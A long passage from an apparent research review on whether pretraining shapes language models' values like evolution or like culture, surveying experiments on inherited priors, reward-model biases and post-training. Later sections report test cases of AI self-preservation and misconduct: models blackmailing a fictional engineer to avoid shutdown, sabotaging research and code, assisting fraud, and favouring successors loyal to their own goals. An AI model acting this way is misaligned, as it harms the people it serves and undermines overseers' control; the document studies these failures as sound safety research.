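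The cultural and evolved-prior readings both predict that reward added during pretraining will last longer than reward added afterward. The cultural reading predicts this because a child's drives influence what she takes from her culture, and the evolved-prior reading because an innate endowment is usually harder to change than the effects of upbringing. If early reward does last longer, that counts only against the view that pretraining is like neither. Korbak and colleagues found an advantage to using preferences during pretraining, but this can't decide between the two human comparisons. A fair test would have to give the early-reward and late-reward models the same total amounts of text and reward.

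Light reward can't separate the cultural reading from the "neither" reading, since both predict quick and humanlike results. Only heavy reward can, but someone who expects humanlike conduct to disappear can always reply, if it persists, that the reward was not heavy enough. Training copies of one model at several reward strengths and looking for a trend would be a better test. Even then, if the humanlike conduct disappeared, supporters of an evolved prior could say that enough training will overwhelm any prior, as in the toy model.

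It is hard to test how a model behaves when no one is observing it. The model can only guess from its prompt whether anyone will grade its answer, and Byrnes expects heavily trained models to adjust their conduct to the kind of grading they seem to face. A deployed model's parameters also usually stay fixed, in which case it can't unlearn its good conduct when the grading stops. A child is still learning after her parents stop praising her, and her good habits could fade, so it is more impressive when she goes on behaving well.

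In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulate a learner that continues learning after its caregiver has gone. The caregiver's feedback trains an internal model of social reward, which then supplies rewards in the caregiver's absence and keeps the learner from losing what it was taught. This internal model is close to Byrnes's imagined audience. None of the three readings includes the claim that pretraining provides such a reward model, so all of them are compatible with a language model's good conduct fading if developers go on training it for something else.

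An empathy-style reward depends on how the other person fares, so it makes little difference whether anyone is watching the model. To test the model, researchers would have to hide the consequences instead. Suppose developers reward a model according to users' moods at the end of a conversation, and a user asks whether to put her savings into her brother-in-law's restaurant. Encouragement would please her now, and any losses would come long after her mood was measured. If training has tied the reward to the ordinary concept of consideration, the model will probably warn her anyway. If heavy training has replaced that concept with whatever raises the measured mood, it will probably tell her that the restaurant sounds wonderful.

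## Does pretraining supply a way of learning or particular knowledge?

A newborn can learn Polish or Korean but speaks neither, whereas a base model trained on text in both languages can already write both. It can also produce recipes, prayers and insults in each. If pretraining plays the role of evolution, we might expect it to produce a model that learns quickly, but not one that already knows so much. Simple arithmetic shows that evolution could have passed on only a limited amount of information.

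### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the size of the human genome with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. Each of the genome's 3 billion letters is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need

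10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits are too few to specify every connection in the brain by a factor of about 600,000, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. The shortfall would be larger if the genome also had to record the strength of each connection, and it must hold instructions for the rest of the body too. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genes to specify in detail. Human genes have to supply rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it is useful, because rules that have to serve many parts of the brain are likely to be general.

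Language models have no such bottleneck between pretraining and post-training. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and its post-training started with all of that data. Zador draws the same contrast with transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a trained network for a new task and usually keep all or most of its connections.

A small genome can still encode a good deal of skill. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, citing deer mice, which dig the burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compressed artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further learning, the compressed networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. So a genome is too small to hold anything like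 the contents of a web archive, but its size doesn't rule out innate abilities.

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops, one changing the genome over generations and the other changing a brain within a lifetime. Like Amodei, he thinks training a network has to do both jobs at once.

### Evolution as a search over designs

Byrnes thinks evolution most resembles a search over architectures, learning settings and reward functions, all of which engineers choose before training starts. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he prefers to compare the genome to a program's code. In pretraining, by contrast, an already designed network learns from data.

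A commenter objected that genes connect the eyes to much the same patch of cortex in everybody, which limits what that patch can learn so much that it amounts to pretraining. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network is wired to look for the same patterns in every part of a picture. It learns different things than a fully connected network does, but nobody would say that choosing the wiring had pretrained it. He added that two networks with the same design and similar data may end up much alike, even from different random starting points, so a trait that all adults share may have been absent from the newborn cortex. The commenter agreed that "pretraining" had been the wrong word.

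Zador also thinks that evolution selects wiring rules, and he gives convolutional networks as an example of the kind of constraint it might find. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. One of Zador's examples of innate behaviour is a mouse's reaction to a looming shape, which Byrnes attributes to the brainstem rather than the cortex.

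Byrnes uses the genome's small size to support his theory. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. He doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify their exact connections, so he expects the mixing to be random at small scales. Whatever receives the mixed signals would then have to learn what to do with them. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring, which supports his argument. But the argument covers only regions that mix signals in this way, which he says include many areas of the cortex but not all.

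In *Towards a neural architecture of language*, the psychologist Frank van der Velde (2022) makes a simpler objection to treating pretraining as a stand-in for the evolution of human language ability. Pretraining on English, he argues, prepares a model only for English, while a child will learn any language it hears. His claim about models is too strong, because earlier research found that training on music or computer code can help a network learn a human language afterwards. But a model pretrained on English does already know English, unlike a newborn baby.

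### Training a network to be a good learner

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) distinguish pre-training from what they call prior-training. Pre-training gives a network information that provides a head start on a later task, while prior-training prepares it to learn a range of tasks.

The difference lies in what each procedure tries to make small. Let θ be the network's parameters and L the penalty for bad predictions. Pretraining looks for a θ that makes this small:

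L(θ, text).

Prior-training looks for a θ that makes this small:

the average, over many languages ℓ, of L(θ_ℓ, new examples of ℓ).

Here θ_ℓ is the network's parameters after it starts at θ and trains briefly on a few examples of language ℓ. A network could predict every language badly at θ and still do very well by this measure if it improved quickly.

McCoy and Griffiths began with a Bayesian model that gave higher probabilities to artificial languages with simple rules. Each language was a set of strings of letters. One consisted of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, similar to how English adds one phrase after another in "under the vase on the table in the library". They sampled 25,000 languages from this model. For each one, they copied a neural network, trained the copy on 10 to 200 strings, tested it on new strings, and used the copy's mistakes to adjust the original network's starting parameters.

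They then tested the network on 56 new languages. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for such problems, while the same network with an ordinary random start needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program. As a control, they pretrained a network on all 25,000 languages in the usual way, and it did substantially worse than the prior-trained network. Both networks had the same data, so the training procedure must account for the difference.

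The advantage was much smaller on real English. The researchers used 8.5 million words spoken by parents to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The prior-trained network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. Prior-training helped more when text was scarce. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the prior-trained network scored 51.2 and the ordinary one 57.4. Prior-training also helped with sentences containing a series of stacked phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", because the artificial languages had prepared the network for that structure.

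Researchers disagree about what the network had acquired. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that such training gives networks useful internal mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simple languages. They also found that training on one well-chosen language can help as much as training on 5,000. Counting is itself a particular skill, so readiness to learn is harder to separate from knowledge than the two formulas suggest.

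### Three artificial inheritances

Researchers have since given networks other kinds of inheritance. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) passed on a wiring pattern. They trained a network of 124 million connections on 4 billion tokens of web text, deleted the weakest fifth of the connections, and reset each of the others to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign. They repeated this over six generations until about a quarter of the connections remained. The resulting pattern fits in about 16 megabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for the text.

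Kotar and Tuckute then started a new network from this pattern and trained it on 100 million different tokens, about as much language as a child encounters by the age of ten. They compared it with a network that had an equally sparse but random pattern, and with an ordinary network with all its connections. The network with the inherited pattern did best at predicting web text and on two standard tests of common sense and general knowledge. The network with the random pattern did worst at prediction, so sparseness alone can't explain the benefit. A larger network, pruned from 417 million connections to 109 million, predicted about as well after 100 million tokens as the ordinary 124-million-connection network did after 4 billion.

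But the inherited pattern came from web text, and the new network then learned from more web text, so the pattern may contain a lot of information about English. Training a network with the same pattern on Finnish would help show how much.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026) describes a model of 300 million parameters that trained on no human language. Its training data was 150 billion bytes produced by randomly generated programs. Each program was a small network of 8 to 32 nodes that influenced one another and produced one byte at a time. Some nodes changed only every few steps, which created long-range patterns like those in ordinary text. Every training sequence came from a new program, so the model could predict a sequence well only by working out its pattern from the beginning of that sequence.

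The researchers then fixed the parameters and gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. Random guessing scores eight bits per byte, and lower is better. After a million bytes of an unfamiliar language, or about 200,000 words in English, the model's score had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4. As a check, the researchers also gave it the binary digits of π, which have no pattern that it could find from earlier digits. Its score stayed at one bit per digit, the same as guessing. The model also beat standard compression programs on six other kinds of data, by a clear margin on source code (1.54 bits per byte against 1.82 for the best of them) but only slightly on DNA (1.94 against 1.99).

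It still predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. Human language also influenced it indirectly, because the researchers chose the program generator's settings by how well the resulting model predicted real languages. This selection is quite close to Byrnes's picture of evolution, in which experience of the world affects the design without being written into it.

*PRECOCIAL*, also from October 2026, automates the search for a good generator. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly rewrites a program that produces strings of abstract symbols, and a check rejects programs that use English words. A tiny network of 690,000 parameters trains on the program's output and then on a target dataset. The search keeps a rewrite only if the network does at least as well as it did with the best program so far. To compare programs fairly, the researchers used each one to pretrain a fresh network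 for 60,000 steps, then trained that network on the target for 10,000. The table gives the resulting per-byte perplexities (lower is better).

| Target dataset | Program found by the search | Hand-written program | No synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 5.28 | 5.47 | 5.60 |
| Short stories | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| Python source code | 3.21 | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| Python functions | 4.00 | 4.50 | 5.51 |

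The search beat the hand-written program on all four datasets, though on Python source code it did no better than skipping synthetic pretraining. Its lead over the other programs fell from between 0.78 and 1.55 after 2,000 steps of training on the target to between 0.06 and 0.14 after 20,000, so the synthetic pretraining mostly made learning faster.

Another control tested whether the programs were passing on knowledge of the target task. Networks without synthetic pretraining solved none of the block-stacking puzzles. Networks pretrained with the search's programs solved 21.6 per cent when Claude had seen examples of the puzzles, and 19.6 per cent when the researchers had hidden the task from it. Results varied widely between runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But none of the 298 rules that Claude added without seeing the task had anything to do with planning.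 Most of the benefit seems to have come from general patterns such as nesting and copying. Claude had itself learned from human text, so its ideas about which patterns to try may owe something to culture.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A supporter of the evolved-prior reading can reply that ordinary pretraining also produces a way of learning. Suppose a user tells a model that in an invented language "blick" means one cup, "blicku" means two cups and "dorf" means one spoon. A capable model will call two spoons "dorfu", although its parameters have not changed. GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability on a large scale, and its only training was predicting the next token.

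One theory, which *Learning to Learn a Language* adopts for its own model, treats learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference:

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | prompt, s) · p(s | prompt).

The sum runs over the possible sources s of the text. The model averages the sources' predictions, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. For the model trained on synthetic languages, the sources are random programs, while for a base model they are more like the kinds of author and document in its corpus.

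So the reply is correct but incomplete, and Karpathy's argument that pretraining makes later training with rewards workable also depends on more than stored facts. McCoy and Griffiths accept that ordinary pretraining changes how a network learns, but describe this as an indirect by-product. They also point out that if ChatGPT does well on a test of language learning, nobody can tell whether it learns readily or was already trained on the language.

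A readiness to learn can also come from culture. A girl who has learned to read can teach herself chess from a book, though her literacy isn't innate. Lecture slides by Zador go further and state that other animals learn about as well as people do, and that people have better priors "acquired through cultural transmission". A good prior in a base model is therefore poor evidence that the model resembles a newborn.

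Learning from a prompt also differs from post-training because it doesn't change the model's parameters and lasts only while the text remains in the model's context. A model that learns an invented plural from two examples might still need very many rewards during post-training to become reliably considerate.

### Readiness and values

The Bayesian formula suggests how a base model can take on a set of values so quickly. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to the author being a strict moralist of 1930, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. After three sentences, the odds have moved from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour. The model can then write like the moralist because it learned how during pretraining. The synthetic-language model had to read hundreds of thousands of words to become reasonably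 good at predicting English, because it had not learned any English beforehand.

An inherited readiness to learn would let a child grow up in any culture, and the people around her determine which one. A base model has already absorbed many cultures before developers reward it for anything. In this respect pretraining is closer to cultural learning, though no child absorbs hundreds of cultures without settling into one. Pope's comparison of AI training to a person's lifetime also fits better here than a comparison to evolution.

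A readiness to learn values may make some values easier to learn than others. Prior-training helped a network most with the sentence structures it had been prepared for, and an evolved readiness might similarly help children learn about fairness more quickly than rules about fasting. A base model might show the same bias, because the people who wrote its training text had inherited it.

None of these studies measured values. Their networks predicted text, solved puzzles and, in Kotar and Tuckute's case, matched human reading times and brain activity. None of the networks inherited a reward function, although Byrnes includes reward functions among the things evolution searches over. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise argues that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored which training signals to use.

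Researchers could first test values by training two networks, one with a synthetic inheritance and one with a random start, on text that mentions two norms equally often, perhaps one about sharing food and one about whistling indoors. They would measure how much text each network needs to learn each norm. To better approximate a child's situation, they could let the search choose a reward as well as a program, and keep that reward active while the network trains on its first human text. They could then train one copy on writing from before 1931 and another on modern writing, and see which values the two share.

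## How much of the pretrained starting point survives later training

A simpler way to study inheritance is to give two different existing pretrained models the same later training and see which differences remain, much as one might compare two adopted babies raised by the same family.

### Love and freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models in this way. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. The study examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

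They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply, which gives a complete ranking instead of a sample of answers. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

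The new study used 54 question wordings, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("friends", "love"). On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, so the models didn't simply rank certain words higher regardless of the question.

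The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama. Both families therefore had more communion than agency words at the top, but the gap was larger for Gemma.

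A second word list, covering moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the pattern was the same whether the models were asked about the best thing or the worst, so those differences may have little to do with approval.

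The lean might have come from Google's and Meta's own post-training, because developers usually build reward models from models already trained to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assign to 82 of the words before and after that post-training. They found the same split at both stages.

They also calculated the reward that would turn one language model into the other. By the formula for training with a KL penalty, this depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. To keep out tokens that neither model would ever produce, they weighted this by the average probability, giving each token a score of

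½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Of 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size.

That is some evidence of what happens when models share a corpus, since models of different sizes within a family learn from much the same text. Here they lean the same way, as the cultural reading predicts. But they also share a developer and have similar architectures and post-training, any of which could help explain the result.

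To find out how long the lean lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, offsetting the difference took about 100,000 preferences. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and it still differed from the others after 106,000 preferences. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, but that team's training method preserves the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved the lean as well.

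If heavy training erased the starting point, as the "neither" reading suggests, all the gaps should have closed, but only one did. A few million preferences might still close them all.

### When the judge has the same background

The approval signal in these experiments comes partly from pretraining. People choose between answers, and the reward model uses what it learned from its pretraining text to extend their choices to answers nobody has rated. If developers then use the reward model to train a model from the same family, pretraining affects the outcome through both models.

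Suppose a model is twice as likely to output "love" as "freedom", and human raters have no preference between them, but a reward model built on the same base scores "love" half a point higher. With the KL penalty's strength β set at 1, reward training would make "love" 2 × e^0.5, or about 3.3, times as likely as "freedom". Halving β would raise the ratio to 5.4 because the reward is also higher for "love", although weakening the penalty normally reduces the starting model's influence.

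This makes it harder to tell whether a model that keeps its original values under heavy reward does so because the values withstood the training or because the training rewarded them. A similar problem arises in studying human families, since parents pass on both genes and opinions to the children they praise.

### Teaching different models the same things

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the influence of the starting model with that of the preference data and the training method. They used tests of tact. In one, somebody has baked a cake that the speaker would give, say, one star out of five, and the model chooses one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a psychological theory of polite speech, in which a speaker chooses remarks according to a weighted sum:

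total value = w₁ × information + w₂ × the listener's feelings + w₃ × the impression the speaker makes.

The last term covers how informative or kind the speaker wants to seem, so it has something in common with Byrnes's Approval Reward.

Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, for eight runs in total. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, while HH-RLHF emphasises being helpful and harmless. The methods were PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty, and DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

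The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Whichever model the researchers started from, training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information than training on HH-RLHF did, while HH-RLHF generally led to a higher weight on feelings. But with either dataset and either method, Qwen put more weight on information and less on the speaker's impression than Llama did. The preference data affected both models in similar ways, and much of the difference between them remained.

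The four PPO runs did converge on one measure, the balance the speaker wants to project between being informative and being kind, where 1 means entirely informative. All four ended near 0.7, whereas under DPO Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed more balanced. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and is also one of the ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' study. Sharing a reward model could explain why the runs converged, though this is a guess. If so, the reward overrode a difference between the starting models, but it may have replaced that difference with the leanings of ArmoRM's own base model.

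Both starting models had already been through their developers' post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) avoided this problem by starting from two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model was trained on the dataset of example conversations and tasks that normally follows its pretraining, and on the other model's dataset, three times with different random seeds.

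Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases in finished models, including the framing effect, as when someone prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. They then tested whether the models' bias scores grouped better by base model or by the dataset used in later training. Their measure is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for no grouping. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by later dataset 0.028 and at random 0.014. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had trained. The base model mattered more than the later dataset, but 0.104 is a low score, and models with the same base still varied a good deal.

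Their results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, are more suggestive. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their usual later training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still developed negative scores on this bias and a related one, and most T5 models developed positive scores. The base models therefore seem to have had dispositions that showed only after further training, much as an inherited tendency to go bald may not show until middle age.

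This is the best evidence so far for the evolved-prior reading, but it doesn't show that the disposition came from text. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could explain the disposition instead. Cognitive biases are also fairly different from values such as kindness.

### Opinions that change quickly

Later training can override a base model's opinions within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this in four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models. At intervals during post-training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

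When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its replies on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points. That share was close to its peak after the first 9 per cent of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These results match the datasets, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The developers of both datasets had meant to teach models to follow instructions, not what to think about immigration.

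Training on standard preference datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though on climate change one method increased supportive replies by 27 points. They found that the better and worse answers in these datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in style.

To test a stronger signal, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO greatly strengthened a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards one it rarely took. PPO hardly changed the model's stance on immigration in either direction. Weakening the KL penalty allowed larger changes, so PPO's small effect was at least partly due to the penalty.

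Bhatia and colleagues measured the positions models express on topics such as politics, and Itzhak and colleagues measured cognitive biases such as the framing effect, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Conversation datasets contain many replies about politics but little about the framing effect. A new diplomat likewise learns within weeks not to give her opinion on immigration, but she may still hold it, and she goes on making the same mistakes about probability. A neutral reply shows what a model has learned to say in that situation, and we cannot tell from Bhatia and colleagues' method whether the model would take its old position elsewhere.

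Training on examples, which uses the same next-token task as pretraining, changed the model most. In that stage, new text replaced the effect of old text. Training on rewards came later and changed the model less, partly because the KL penalty kept it close to what it had learned from the examples.

### Do models spring back?

Post-training could change a model's behavior only superficially, leaving its pretrained tendencies in place. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* by comparing the huge pretraining corpus to a stiff spring and the small set of post-training examples to a loose spring joined to its end. Pulling on the pair stretches the loose spring more, so further training of almost any kind should disturb the effects of post-training first.

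In one experiment, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during post-training, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers produced a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

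In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but became negative faster and ended up more negative. The decline slowed after a sharp initial fall, which was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Experiments with safe and unsafe conversations gave similar results.

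Ji and colleagues interpret the fall as a return to the pretrained state. But the models were being trained on negative reviews, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without that training. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also been trained more on writing film reviews in general, which could help it learn to write hostile ones. Further training on unrelated text, such as recipes or computer code, would better test whether models return to their pretrained state.

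Their mathematics also leaves out the order of training. It treats the model as fitting the pretraining text, the post-training examples and the new data at once, each weighted by its size. In practice order matters, because a small amount of recent text can have a large effect.

Even a clear return to old habits would fit both human comparisons, so changing particular parts of the text is more informative.

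### Changing the stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* compares models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text came from generated documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a serious choice and behaves well or badly. Another model was trained with most discussion of AI removed.

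The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often base models chose the bad option. The researchers had written documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
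|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results favour the cultural reading. A small amount of text on one subject changed the model's behaviour on that subject, including in situations the text had not described. A supporter of the evolved-prior reading can say that the documents became part of the model's endowment, but that endowment would then depend on which stories are in circulation, which makes it hard to distinguish from a culture.

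The effect of the good documents survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The post-training safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AI deception or power-seeking. More relevant examples might have reduced the gap. The test also uses multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure what a model would do with real tools.

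Unexpectedly, the model with the bad documents started out worse than the model with ordinary text but finished better after the same post-training, though not as well as the one with the good documents. The researchers suggest that seeing a lot of bad conduct may make such conduct easier for later training to target. A reader of crime novels might similarly grasp a warning about fraud more quickly than someone who had never heard of it. A worse starting point doesn't always lead to a worse result, so it is too simple to picture pretraining as a set of inclinations that partly wears off.

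Text can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and trained them on documents discussing a statement of how they should behave, before the usual training on good conduct. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their documents had discussed different statements. This comes close to the test of giving the same reward to models trained on different corpora, although the later training need not involve a reward. The cultural reading predicts this result, because a learner uses the ideas it already has to work out what an example illustrates.

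### Early or late

*Alignment Pretraining* also tested timing. Before post-training, some models saw the good documents throughout training, some only in the last 9 per cent, and some only in the final 1 per cent. The later the documents came, the more they changed the base model. After post-training, the models that saw them throughout chose the bad option 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for those that saw them only at the very end. That is a small difference, given that the first group saw about ten times as many of these documents.

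This result fits the "neither" reading better than either human comparison, since both comparisons predict that early influences last longer. But the experiment used text rather than rewards, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so the 2-point difference could be due to chance.

Korbak and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment that using human preferences throughout pretraining worked better than correcting a model afterwards, which seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*. But even the last documents the model saw in *Alignment Pretraining* came before it had learned to be an assistant. It may matter more that the material comes as ordinary text, before the model learns to be an assistant, than that it comes near the beginning.

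### Blackmail and science fiction

In tests from 2025, Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: Anthropic's training in good conduct had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, training in other skills had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

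The researchers think the model behaved badly in the test largely because almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the test had the model act on its own with tools. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct may have depended on playing the character of Claude. Bad conduct also fell during reward training, which is evidence that the rewards weren't causing it.

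Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in science fiction often do. To change that expectation of how AIs behave, they trained a base model on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Misconduct fell, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow), cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers report that such improvements lasted through reward training.

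Good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so their success doesn't prove that science fiction caused it. Removing text is a more direct test, and in *Alignment Pretraining* it reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent. But that filter also removed news and research about AI, so testing whether fiction was responsible would require removing only the fiction.

The evolved-prior reading predicts that a model will drift back towards its base tendencies when it is unobserved. Claude seems to have drifted back in a similar way in a situation its training had not covered. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right, it fell back on a stock character from novels and films, which humans are not born with.

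Later training could also remove most of the behaviour, and its content mattered more than its quantity. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set brought it to about 1 per cent. The researchers then got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which an AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma. The quality of the replies also mattered, since the rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution.

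If pretraining is like cultural learning, we would expect light training to have this effect. Advice about someone else's dilemma can change what a learner does in its own only if the learner already understands a good deal about both. The experiments mostly used examples rather than rewards, though Kutasov and colleagues say rewards based on the same prompts had similar effects.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. However, a perfect score can hide misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models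 sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A blackmail test can't show whether those failures come from stories in the pretraining text, from rewards for finishing tasks or from something else.

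## What empathy and approval rewards have done in experiments

Anthropic reduced Claude's blackmail mainly by training it on more text. Other researchers have directly rewarded learners for treating others well. Some of these learners were small networks that started with random parameters and learned by playing simple games, without any text. Anything they did for others must therefore have come from the reward and the game.

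### Guilt and envy among apple pickers

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents rewards that fell when some players did better than others. In a game called Cleanup, five agents shared a grid and earned a point for each apple they picked, but the apples stopped growing when waste filled a nearby aquifer. An agent that left to clean missed out on apples, so each did best if the others cleaned, but if none of them cleaned, there would be no apples to pick.

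The researchers calculated each agent's reward as

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/4) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/4) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the agent's own earnings and the sums run over the other four players. (The two penalties used running totals of recent earnings, because players rarely pick apples at the same moment.) The first penalty is a crude form of envy and the second a crude form of guilt. If an agent had ten apples and the other four had two each, guilt would cost it 8β points, or 0.4 at the setting that worked best.

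Agents without these penalties failed to cooperate. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned the aquifer and the group earned much more. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it did in a second game, Harvest, where apples never grow back if players strip an area bare. Players could fine one another, and a single envious agent kept the other four from overpicking, though the fines greatly reduced the group's earnings.

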